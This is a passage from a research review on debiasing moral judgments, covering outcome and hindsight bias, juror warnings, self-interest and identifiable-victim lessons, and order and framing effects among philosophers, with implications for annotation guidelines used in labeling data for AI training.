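Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated the effect of outcomes on judgment by telling raters the risk. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man's heart, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in a list of 15 cases. Across all such pairs, students rated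 the decision higher when it succeeded 44% of the time, higher when it failed 9% of the time, and the same the rest of the time.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not taken it into account, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Telling these students that outcomes shouldn't count would only have repeated a principle most of them already held.

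### Whether outcomes should count

Calling the influence of outcomes a "bias" implies that outcomes should not count, but some philosophers think they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one car hits a child. According to the Control Principle, we can judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. Neither driver controls where the child is, so they should be equally to blame. Yet most of us seem to judge the driver who hits the child more harshly, and American law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in the 1970s as the problem of moral luck.

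Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, argues that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. Michael Zimmerman holds that a successful murderer is responsible for more than a failed one, namely a death, but is no more blameworthy. An annotator could therefore give different answers to "How much is this person responsible for?" and "How blameworthy is this person?" without being biased.

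The outcome is sometimes evidence of carelessness, so even someone who accepts the Control Principle can have a good reason to consider it. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) argues that courts should treat the outcome as evidence and decide how much weight it deserves. Suppose that 10% of audits are careless, and that companies collapse after 20% of careless audits and 5% of careful ones. Of 1,000 audits, 20 careless ones and 45 careful ones precede a collapse, so the probability that a collapsed company's audit was careless is 20/65, or 31%. A juror who followed an instruction to ignore the collapse would stay at 10%, which is too low. *Finding Error* adds that the outcome is especially informative when the defendant was in a position to know the risk and now has a reason to hide it.

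People don't use evidence about outcomes well. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's judgments of auditors with what their own prior beliefs implied. People were too harsh when the probability of negligence was below about 40% and too lenient when it was above that. Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, found that most earlier remedies for outcome bias helped below that line but made the leniency worse above it. An instruction to disregard outcomes can therefore make judgments less accurate when the defendant probably was careless.

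This objection is weaker when the item states the risk, as Baron and Hershey's cases did, because the outcome then adds nothing to what the person deciding could have known. The moral question of whether the outcome should matter remains, and Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to settle it using people's own standards. They argue that a bias is always a departure from some standard. If people think the outcome should matter, they should still judge two cases with different outcomes differently when they see them side by side.

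Kneer and Skoczeń told 84 people about two strawberry farmers who house their workers beside a river. Each farmer spends the year's budget on the workers' kitchens instead of on flood barriers. One farm stays dry, but on the other a downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. More than 60% of participants rated the two farmers as equally negligent and equally blameworthy, but only 49% thought they deserved equal punishment. In a similar experiment about a driver who speeds through an intersection, 86% gave equal blame and 48% equal punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the outcome's effect on blame is a bias, while its effect on punishment reflects what most people think punishment is for, though the size of the effect on punishment may still be biased.

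The test shows which standard most people hold, not which one is correct. About a quarter of participants still blamed the two people differently, and they may sincerely agree with Hartman. As with acts and omissions, the guidelines have to say whether the difference in outcome counts. Here they should also specify whether raters are judging blame or deserved punishment.

### A judge's warning that did not help

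Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran the best-known test of a warning to jurors. American courts often define reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss the accident would cause. In the experiment, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to employ an operator in winter, who could raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the city should hire one if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year.

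Seventy-six Stanford students listened to half an hour of testimony from six witnesses, with slides. One group heard it as a planning meeting before any flood. Another heard it as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery whose owner was suing the city. The chairman told the first group about the 10% rule, and the judge told the second. A third group heard the same trial with a warning. Before the witnesses spoke, the judge asked these students to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine there had been no flood.

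| Group | Verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | The city should hire an operator | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| After the flood | The city was negligent | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| After the flood, with the judge's warning | The city was negligent | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

The warning removed 5% of the gap (1 − (56.0 − 24.0)/(57.7 − 24.0)). The groups were so small that its true effect could be anything from a fall of 29 percentage points in negligence verdicts to a rise of 25, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. But Kamin and Rachlinski also cite three earlier studies in which warning people about hindsight bias made no difference.

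They suggest that the students may have missed the warning in a long trial, or may not have done what it asked. In the studies where considering other outcomes had worked, people had to state or list reasons for them, whereas these students only had to think about them. Another possible reason is that some students chose the verdict first and then a probability to match. Many chose 5% or 15%, one on each side of the 10% line, and people who reached the same verdict gave similar estimates whether or not they knew of the flood. If so, an instruction about how to estimate probability would do little for those students.

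The planning group's judgments aren't necessarily correct either. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm, and Peters notes that researchers had not tested whether judgments made beforehand or afterwards are closer to the true risk. The planning group is still the right comparison for a court, because the legal standard is what seemed reasonable at the time.

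### Which words made a difference

Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002), in *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, had more success with a lawsuit against an auditor. Their simple warning, which Conklin (2022) quotes in full in *I Knew It All Along*, defined hindsight bias, explained that people use the outcome without realizing it, and mentioned that researchers had found the bias in jurors judging auditors. This warning was only weakly effective. A stronger version added that jurors know things the auditor could not have known, such as that a recession would deepen, and that using them is "certainly inappropriate and unfair". This version significantly reduced the effect of the outcome, as did an instruction that stressed how serious the evaluation was.

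This is almost the reverse of Axt's result with applicants for an honour society, where making people aware of an irrelevant feature worked and asking them to be fair did not. Perhaps people already agree that an applicant's looks should not count, while jurors may think a company's collapse is a fair reason to blame its auditor until somebody tells them otherwise. If so, the simple warning failed because it did not make jurors want to correct the bias, which is one of Wilson and Brekke's conditions.

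A rule does not always work. Conklin also describes a study by the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, in which mock jurors decided whether an invention had been obvious at the time. Mandel told them to avoid hindsight and not to consider the inventor's solution, but their judgments stayed biased. The instruction included no reason for the rule, which may be why it failed. Knowing the answer to a puzzle may also change how hard it looks, and people may be unable to undo that at will.

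Evidence from real judges is also mixed. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997), one method brought judges' ratings of auditors back to the level of ratings by judges who had not heard the outcome. According to Conklin, asking judges to explain how things could have turned out differently made no difference.

Conklin thinks warnings in earlier studies failed because they came too late, after jurors had learned the facts. This is only partly true of the Duluth trial, where the judge gave the first warning before the testimony, though after describing the flood. Conklin recruited 132 people online and warned half of them before they knew anything about the case. Everyone then read about either a speech at a political rally that preceded two killings, or a student prank with a fake gun that gave an old man a heart attack. On average, people who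 read the warning put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9%, and the others put it at 56.0%.

Conklin treats these figures as measures of blame, but participants estimated only the likelihood of injury, so the study doesn't show that the warning changed any verdict. No one estimated the risk without knowing the outcome, so it's unclear whether 41.9% is too high, too low or about right. The warning also told participants that people tend to overestimate such risks, and some may have lowered their answers to comply.

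### Changing what jurors know

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies in the remaining experiments, bringing the total to ten experiments and 2,043 participants. Each person now read about only one farmer or driver, with a bad or a harmless ending, and rated the probability of harm, negligence, recklessness, blame and deserved punishment. Some estimated the probability before learning the ending. Some read both possible endings and then learned which had happened. Others read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness had stated the risk (5% for the flood). The table shows the gap between ratings for the bad and the harmless ending, in standard deviations.

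| Remedy | Blame (flood) | Punishment (flood) | Blame (driver) | Punishment (driver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Estimating the risk first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Reading both endings | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.91 |
| Expert's statement of the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

The first row slightly understates how much reading both endings reduced the gaps in the flood story. Kneer and Skoczeń ran a new comparison group for that experiment, with gaps of 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment. Compared with that group, reading both endings removed about half of the blame gap and almost two-thirds of the punishment gap.

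Reading both endings and hearing from the expert were the two remedies that worked best on negligence. After either one, the gap in negligence ratings was no longer statistically significant in either story. Estimating the risk first helped less. In Kneer and Skoczeń's combined analysis of the two stories, it significantly reduced the gap in punishment but not the gaps in negligence or blame.

They explain these results by tracing how the outcome affects blame. In their first experiment, people who read about the flood thought the farmer had less reason to expect a dry year, so they considered her more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Once the analysis allowed for these two steps, the outcome had no significant effect of its own on blame. About two-thirds of its effect on punishment was direct. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, had already found that the outcome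 affects moral judgments through perceived probability and negligence, and Nobes and colleagues (2023) found much the same for negligence and blame, but they leave open whether the cause is hindsight bias or reasonable updating.

An analysis of this kind can't prove the order of the steps, because the same people gave all the ratings in the same sequence and may have kept their later answers consistent with their earlier ones. The expert's testimony is a better test because it gives participants the probability directly. If the outcome affected blame only by changing how probable people thought it had been, the gap in blame should have vanished, but some of it remained in both stories. One reason may be that more than half of the participants in the flood experiment still put the risk above the expert's 5%. *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases* (Kadous, 2001) proposes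 another possible reason, that jurors treat the bad feeling they get from a bad outcome as information about blame.

In Kamin and Rachlinski's Duluth trial, the judge asked jurors to imagine other outcomes, while Kneer and Skoczeń wrote the other outcome into the story. A project writing guidelines for moral labels could use Kneer and Skoczeń's method, but it would be changing the items as well as the instructions.

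A labeling project could also leave out the outcome. Some legal scholars want juries to decide on negligence before they hear about the injury, and Peters reports a mock trial in which defendants won more often when jurors decided liability before hearing testimony about damages. Conklin points out that real jurors would still guess that somebody got hurt, or might see the plaintiff arrive in a wheelchair. An annotator who reads that a farmer spent the flood budget on kitchens has no such clue if the project cuts the last sentence, which gives the outcome.

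Some items have to include the outcome, for example when a chatbot user asks whether a friend was to blame for an accident. The project could then state how high the risk was beforehand, but somebody has to estimate it. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that an expert's estimate has so much influence that courts should be careful about who provides it. Likewise, a developer who writes "5%" into an item largely determines whether labelers judge the person negligent.

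## Teaching people about a specific moral bias

Hindsight bias is partly a mistake about probability, so experts can reduce it by telling people how large the risk was. Other biases in moral judgment come from feelings, so giving people a figure won't correct them. Researchers have tried short lessons on two such biases. Self-interest bias is the tendency to judge a wrongdoer more kindly when the wrong benefits oneself. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one particular person than to many people presented only as statistics. Each lesson removed the bias in its first test, but later experiments cast doubt on both results.

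### A lesson about self-interest

People don't seem to notice self-interest bias in themselves. The experiments in *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Behavior* suggest this is because they overlook their own emotional reactions when they predict how they would judge. A lesson might therefore help by telling them to look for those reactions.

Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) recruited 688 Americans online for *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (the abstract gives 668, but the analysis includes 688). Each participant spent a minute typing out tongue twisters, believing that another participant was doing the same and that a third person, the "decider", would then choose how much of a £1 bonus each typist would lose. The other participant and the decider did not exist, and bots wrote the messages in the chat room where everyone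 seemed to meet.

All participants learned that they had made mistakes 23.4% of the time and the other typist 12.1%. Half of them then learned that the decider had taken 25p from them and 75p from the other typist, which was unjust but saved them money. The rest learned that the decider had taken 75p from them and 25p from the other typist, which was just but cost them more. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the decider was just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

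Half of the participants read a short text about self-interest bias and how to avoid it by following norms before they heard the decision. They then marked two statements true or false. One defined the bias. The other was that, to avoid it, people should judge others by whether their actions break a norm such as fairness, and not by their own interests. More than 90% marked each statement true.

| Decider | No lesson | Lesson | Change |
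|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust, saved the participant money | 4.35 | 4.06 | −0.29 |
| Just, cost the participant money | 3.88 | 4.32 | +0.44 |
| Gap | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.73 |

By the usual formula, the lesson removed 155% of the gap, reversing it to −0.26. The reversed gap was not statistically significant, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the lesson eliminated the bias. The lesson's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because a pilot study found an effect of similar size.

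However, the two versions of the case differ in more than the feature that should not count. One decider was fair and the other wasn't, and an unbiased rater ought to rate the fair one higher, especially on an item such as "this decider is just". The gap is therefore a mixture:

gap = S − F

S is how much a decider's rating rises for having saved the participant money, and F is how much it rises for having been fair. The lesson changed S − F from 0.47 to −0.26, which could mean that S fell, F rose, or both. F probably rose somewhat, since participants had just agreed that they should judge people by norms such as fairness. But after the lesson they still rated a decider who had cheated a stranger almost as highly as one who had been fair, so S may have remained quite large.

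### Asking people to justify their ratings

Lu and colleagues also tested whether people would be less biased if they had to justify their ratings. This had some promise, because in an earlier experiment, participants who expected an interview about their judgments stopped rating people they liked as more moral. But three experiments with 2,239 people found no benefit.

The first, with 967 people, used the tongue twisters again. Half of the participants knew from the start that they would have to explain their impressions, and later did so in writing. Overall, participants rated the unjust decider who saved them money 0.20 points above the just one who didn't, and the requirement to explain did not significantly change this gap.

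The other experiments used short stories about wrongdoers, such as a student who cheats in an exam or a member of parliament who takes bribes. In one version of each story the wrongdoing served the participant's interests, and in the other it didn't. Among 644 people, half of whom were told to expect a recorded interview with the experimenter, the gap in ratings between the versions was 0.37 points. Expecting the interview did not reduce the gap, although people who had been told about the interview thought one was more likely. Among another 628 people, the gap was 0.39. Telling half of them to justify their ratings by norms of justice made no significant difference. Everyone in this experiment expected an interview, so it tested only the wording of the instructions.

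Lu and colleagues suggest that people who have to explain a judgment find respectable reasons for the one they have already made. In six studies with 1,680 people, reported in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) also found that the bias did not depend on how much mental capacity people had available. Asking raters for a written reason with each label may therefore not remove the bias, even if it makes them think more. The threat of an interview may have been too weak, though, because anonymous online participants may not feel answerable to anyone, as Lu and colleagues point out. A project that reads raters' reasons and challenges poor ones would put more pressure on raters.

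### Why the same lesson failed later

In Lu and colleagues' last experiment, 641 people judged the wrongdoers in the stories, half of them after getting the lesson. Some participants expected an interview about how they had reached their ratings, some expected one about how accurate the ratings were, and some expected none. People rated a wrongdoer at 3.04 when the wrong served their interests and 2.67 when it didn't, a gap of 0.37 again. The lesson did not significantly reduce the gap, whether or not people expected an interview.

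Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because at least 95% of those who read the lesson marked each of the two statements true. The interviews don't seem to have interfered either, since the lesson did no better among people who weren't expecting an interview.

Another possibility is that people reading a story have no real interest at stake. In *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias*, norms mattered more than self-interest when people judged actions they only read about or imagined. But the stories did produce a bias, which was about as large in standard deviations as it had been for untaught participants in the first experiment (0.29 compared with 0.30).

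The sample may have been too small to detect an effect of the lesson. Lu and colleagues chose its size to detect the bias, and detecting a change in the bias takes many more people. If the gap had been 0.37 points without the lesson and zero with it, an experiment of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. But the lesson probably did little, because the overall gap was 0.37 points both here and in the earlier interview experiment with the same stories. If the lesson had removed the bias in the half of participants who read it, the gap here should have been about half as large.

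Lu and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that the first experiment included a just decider while the stories included only wrongdoers. This fits the formula above. If the lesson makes people care more about fairness, it would move their ratings of a just and an unjust decider apart, and so appear to remove the bias. It would lower their ratings of two equally unjust people by about the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Both results could then occur even if the lesson never reduced the effect of self-interest.

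A clearer test would use the penalties again, but compare participants' ratings of an unjust decider who favoured them with their ratings of an equally unjust one who favoured somebody else. The difference would be due to self-interest alone.

### Changed minds or expected answers

Even a clean result would leave doubt about whether the lesson changed participants' judgments or only their ratings. In the first experiment, participants read how they ought to judge people, agreed with it in a test, and almost immediately rated a case that matched the description. Some may have given the rating they thought the researchers wanted while thinking no worse of the decider who had saved them 50p.

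Lu and colleagues' results don't suggest that people simply gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anyone trying to do that could have rated the unjust decider very low, but the average rating after the lesson was 4.06, just above the midpoint of the scale. People could have complied just as easily in the experiment with the stories, and there is no sign that they did.

The first experiment still can't show whether anyone's opinion of the decider changed. Researchers could find out by measuring something that participants wouldn't connect with the lesson, such as whether they would trust the decider with money in a later game. They could also test participants some weeks later without mentioning the lesson, as Sellier and colleagues did with their business students. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have worked in the first experiment because it was so recent.

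The doubt matters less to a developer who only wants raters to apply a rule. For that developer, the expected answer is the correct label, as long as raters still give it when the lesson is no longer fresh.

### A lesson about identifiable victims

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, measured what people did with their own money. They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 in one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children to relieve hunger in southern Africa and Ethiopia. Some letters had a photograph and short description of a little girl. Others had only statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting three million children in Malawi.

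Half of the people first read that "people typically react more strongly to specific people who have problems" than to statistics. The example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue, but the thousands of children who will die in car accidents in the coming year rarely get such a reaction.

| Letter | Average gift, no lesson | Average gift, lesson |
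|---|---|---|
| One girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |
| Gap | $1.66 | $0.10 |
| Both letters together | $2.00 | $1.31 |

The lesson shrank the gap by $1.56, or 94%, but almost entirely by reducing gifts to the girl, so the average donation fell by about a third. Each group had only about 30 people, so the estimate is rough, and the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $0.20 to $2.90.

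Small and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argue that a picture of a child quickly arouses sympathy, and that careful thought can weaken the influence of this feeling but can't easily create sympathy for a statistic. The lesson did not significantly change how upset or sympathetic people said they were. Their feelings predicted their donations best when they had read about the girl without the lesson, which might mean that the lesson led people to discount their sympathy. But the groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance.

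The researchers also considered whether people were giving the answer they thought was expected. They reasoned that someone trying to please them should have given more in response to the statistics as well as less to the girl. But people might have taken "react more strongly" as a hint that they were giving the girl too much. Small and colleagues therefore taught 99 new people either that people react more strongly to individuals or that they react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 across the four combinations of wording and letter, and neither the wording nor the type of letter made a significant difference.

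This is only weak evidence against the worry, because each group had about 25 people and the study had no untaught group. Two further experiments are better evidence, because people gave the girl less in them without any lesson about bias. In one, with 159 people, the girl's letter brought in an average of $2.38, but only $1.43 when it also included the statistics. In the other, with 165 people, those who had just done arithmetic problems gave the girl $1.19, and those who had just answered questions about their feelings gave her $2.34. Neither task made much difference to gifts in response to statistics.

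### The original effect is in doubt

Researchers have since had trouble finding the identifiable victim effect. FORRT's replication database entry, *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one attempt to repeat Small and colleagues' work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as failed. In that attempt, whether the victim was identifiable accounted for roughly none of the variation in giving (0.3% at most), compared with about 6% in Small and colleagues' first experiment.

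Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) also found no support for the effect when they closely repeated another well-known experiment, from 2005, with 2,003 Americans. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim affected people's emotions but did not make them more willing to donate. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports that appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many. In a published peer review, Feldman, who also worked on the Majumder study, lists further tests, including three studies with 1,508 people that found no overall effect of identifiability. The list also includes some weak or positive results, so the effect may exist in some settings.

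This also undermines the evidence about the lesson, because a lesson can't close a gap that doesn't exist. In Small and colleagues' first experiment, three of the four groups gave between $1.17 and $1.36, and only the untaught people who read about the girl gave much more. The evidence for both the bias and the lesson's benefit depends on that one group. Chance alone doesn't explain the result very well, because the girl's letter also brought in more than $2.30 in two later experiments. Perhaps the effect was real for people on that campus who had cash in hand, but does not extend to other settings. Either way, the experiment is poor evidence of how such a lesson would affect people in general.

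A project should check that its own raters show a bias before teaching them about it, because raters who correct for a bias they don't have will create one in the opposite direction.

### Levelling down

Whether or not it replicates, Small and colleagues' first experiment illustrates a problem with using the bias gap to judge a lesson. A lesson can narrow the gap by lowering the higher judgment without raising the lower one. Philosophers who write about equality use the term "levelling down" for the similar case of making people equal by taking from those who have more and giving nothing to those who have less.

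In the nurse example, a rule in the guidelines settled which label was right, so a project could check whether raters had moved toward it. But Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to donate, so they can't tell whether people gave too much to the girl or too little in response to the statistics. In their view, the bias is only that people care inconsistently. The lesson made people more consistent, but the charity received less money and no hungry child was better off. They also suggest that favouring identifiable victims may be the best arrangement available if people would otherwise give less overall.

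Careful thought can also make judgments more equal by increasing help for people who would otherwise get less. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Linda Skitka and others, in which people decided who deserved subsidised AIDS drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for catching the disease than to other patients. Without the distraction, liberals were more generous to the patients they blamed and helped them as much as the others, while conservatives still helped them less.

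To find out which judgment moved, a project needs to report the average of the two labels as well as the gap between them:

label for version 1 = average + gap/2

label for version 2 = average − gap/2

In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, the average rating hardly changed (4.12 without the lesson and 4.19 with it), because one decider's rating fell while the other's rose. In Small and colleagues' experiment, the average fell from $2.00 to $1.31. The gap shrank in both experiments, so comparing only the gaps would hide this difference.

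Suppose raters score the harm of an abusive message at 6 out of 7 when it targets a named teenager and at 4 when it targets unnamed users. After a lesson about identifiable victims, they might score both versions at 4. That would close the gap, but a model trained on the labels would learn that abuse is less serious than raters first judged it to be when the victim was named. Scoring both at 6 would also close the gap, so the developer has to decide which result is better.

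Showing raters both versions together to find out which score they prefer on reflection can also influence their choice. Small and colleagues cite experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people were asked to give to one identified child, a group of identified children, or both. People who saw both requests gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them gave anything, and their average gift was lower than among people who saw only one request. The comparison seems to have made giving more equal by reducing it.

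A guideline can state which way raters should correct their scores instead of leaving them to choose. "People react more strongly to named victims" can lead raters to care less about the named victim. "Score harm to unnamed people as you would score the same harm to one person you could picture" is meant to raise the lower score. Small and colleagues' comparison of wordings suggests that describing the bias as a weaker reaction to unnamed victims would not be enough, since neither of their wordings told people what to aim for. They did not test an explicit target, so a project that adopts one should still compare its scores for both named and unnamed victims with those of raters who never saw the instruction.

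## Asking philosophers and lay people to think again

The lessons about self-interest and identifiable victims each described one bias. A project that doesn't know which biases affect its labels might instead ask raters to take their time and look at each case from several sides. Philosophers do this professionally, so it should work for them if it works for anyone. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether it works, using two biases that an annotation project can easily introduce by accident.

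### How order and wording affect verdicts

An order effect occurs when people judge a case differently depending on which case they read before it. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) illustrates this with two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, the familiar version, a bystander can flip a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path.

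Most people think it is wrong to push the man, whichever case they read first, but their view of Switch depends more on the order. People who read Switch first often accept flipping the switch and then still reject pushing the man. People who have just condemned pushing tend to say that flipping the switch is about as bad, so they are more likely to give the two cases the same rating.

A framing effect occurs when the wording of a case sways people's verdicts. The standard example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200. Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. The other wording describes the same outcomes as deaths, so under Program A 600 people will die. People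 tend to choose Program A when they read about lives saved and the riskier Program B when they read about deaths.

### Philosophers show the same order effects

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. The table shows how many people in each group gave Switch and Push the same rating.

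| Group | Read Switch first | Read Push first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that philosophers are less affected. Philosophers and others also showed similar order effects on two other kinds of pair. In one, the two versions differed by luck, such as whether a drunk driver hits a tree or a girl. In the other, they differed by whether someone caused harm by acting or by failing to act, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one. A project would use pairs like these to measure outcome bias or omission bias, so the order in which raters see the two versions can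 distort the measurement.

Order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. After the cases, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why it might be acceptable to flip the switch but not to push the man. Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had read Switch first, compared with 46% if they had read Push first. He concludes that order influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts.

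That conclusion is less certain than the order effect. In a later experiment that asked the same question, 59% of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who had read it second.

### A pause and a request to consider other versions

The later experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested an instruction to reflect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other boxcar case, either Push or a version in which the bystander pulls a lever to drop a person onto the track. They then chose between programs in two disasters, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

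The instruction asked half of the participants to consider arguments for and against the position that first attracted them, and to think about how they would judge other versions of the case, or the same case in different words. A shorter version of the instruction followed each case, and participants then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

This is a consider-the-opposite instruction combined with a pause. Lord, Lepper and Preston told readers which fact to imagine reversed, but here participants had to work out what to vary.

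Participants seem to have taken the instruction seriously. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds without it, and reading the extra text and waiting 15 seconds would not easily explain the whole difference.

Participants who received the instruction judged pushing or dropping the person more harshly, and 39% of them gave their two boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the instruction did not detectably reduce the order effect. Overall, people rated flipping the switch at 3.2 when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

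With this many people, the researchers would very probably have noticed if the instruction had halved the order effect, but they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

The disaster cases were a better test, because the instruction came close to telling participants what to do. Anyone who redescribes "200 people will be saved" as "600 people will die" can compare both wordings. Yet the framing effect was no smaller among participants who received the instruction. On the first disaster they read about, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved, a gap of 47 points. Among the other academics, the gap was 40 points (83% and 43%).

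The psychologist David Mandel argues that such answers may be reasonable, because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same effect on the second disaster as on the first. Instead, participants' second choices moved toward what people usually choose under the opposite wording, as if anchored by the first case.

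### Knowing about the bias in advance

Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, and 62% with framing effects. On the trolley problem, 40% said their opinion had been stable before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these subgroups showed smaller effects than the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

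The philosophers who knew about framing effects were like people who had read a specific bias warning years earlier. Their knowledge did not protect them, perhaps because nothing in the experiment reminded them of it.

Nobody warned the participants about order effects just before they answered, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have helped. When a reader of his blog suggested trying this with philosophers, Schwitzgebel replied that a warning could reduce the order effect or increase it. The effect probably arises partly because people want their second answer to match their first, and a warning might strengthen that wish. He added that even if the warning made philosophers' answers more stable, those answers might be wrong.

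An annotation project can shuffle the items separately for each rater, which reduces order effects without relying on raters to correct themselves. A rater who has just condemned an outrageous act may still judge the next item too harshly, but that item will differ from rater to rater, so order adds noise instead of bias. Shuffling doesn't reduce framing effects, because every rater still reads the same wording.

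### Whether philosophers are the right experts

One reply to these experiments is that philosophers may be expert at something other than judging cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on a short test of reflective thinking, and that philosophy graduate students are better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments. Someone can be good at building a theory from verdicts and still reach those verdicts the way other people do. Professional judgment doesn't always protect people in other fields either, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did.

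Philosophers might also resist some biases but not others. To find out, Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people for five biases. In one case, a man named Carl sees a shark approaching five swimmers. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with the fisherman's death as the ending instead.

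With all five cases combined, the wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem produced the largest effect and was the only case with a clear effect on philosophers. The shark case significantly affected only lay people.

Horvath and Wiegmann think philosophers have a real advantage in the shark case. The evidence for that is weak, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the groups hardly differ. In a discussion below their article, one of them acknowledges that the shark result would not stay significant after a correction for testing several biases. They also say that nobody can predict without experiments which biases philosophers will resist. A developer who hires philosophers to write model answers for practice items could not predict this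 either.

### Whether a pause counts as reflection

Another reply is that waiting 15 seconds is a poor substitute for careful thought. Some philosophers hold that quick answers to questionnaires are weak evidence of the judgments philosophers rely on, which result from reflection. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, call this the reflection defence. They distinguish thin reflection, which requires only attention and effort, from thicker kinds. On Antti Kauppinen's thick version, finding out what someone thinks on reflection requires a dialogue in which a philosopher varies the examples, draws out implications and offers other interpretations.

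Kneer and colleagues tested the thin kind in five experiments with 1,803 crowd workers, whom they paid between 20 and 50 cents. They compared an ordinary questionnaire with four ways of encouraging thought:

- Participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering.
- The researchers promised double pay for the right answer.
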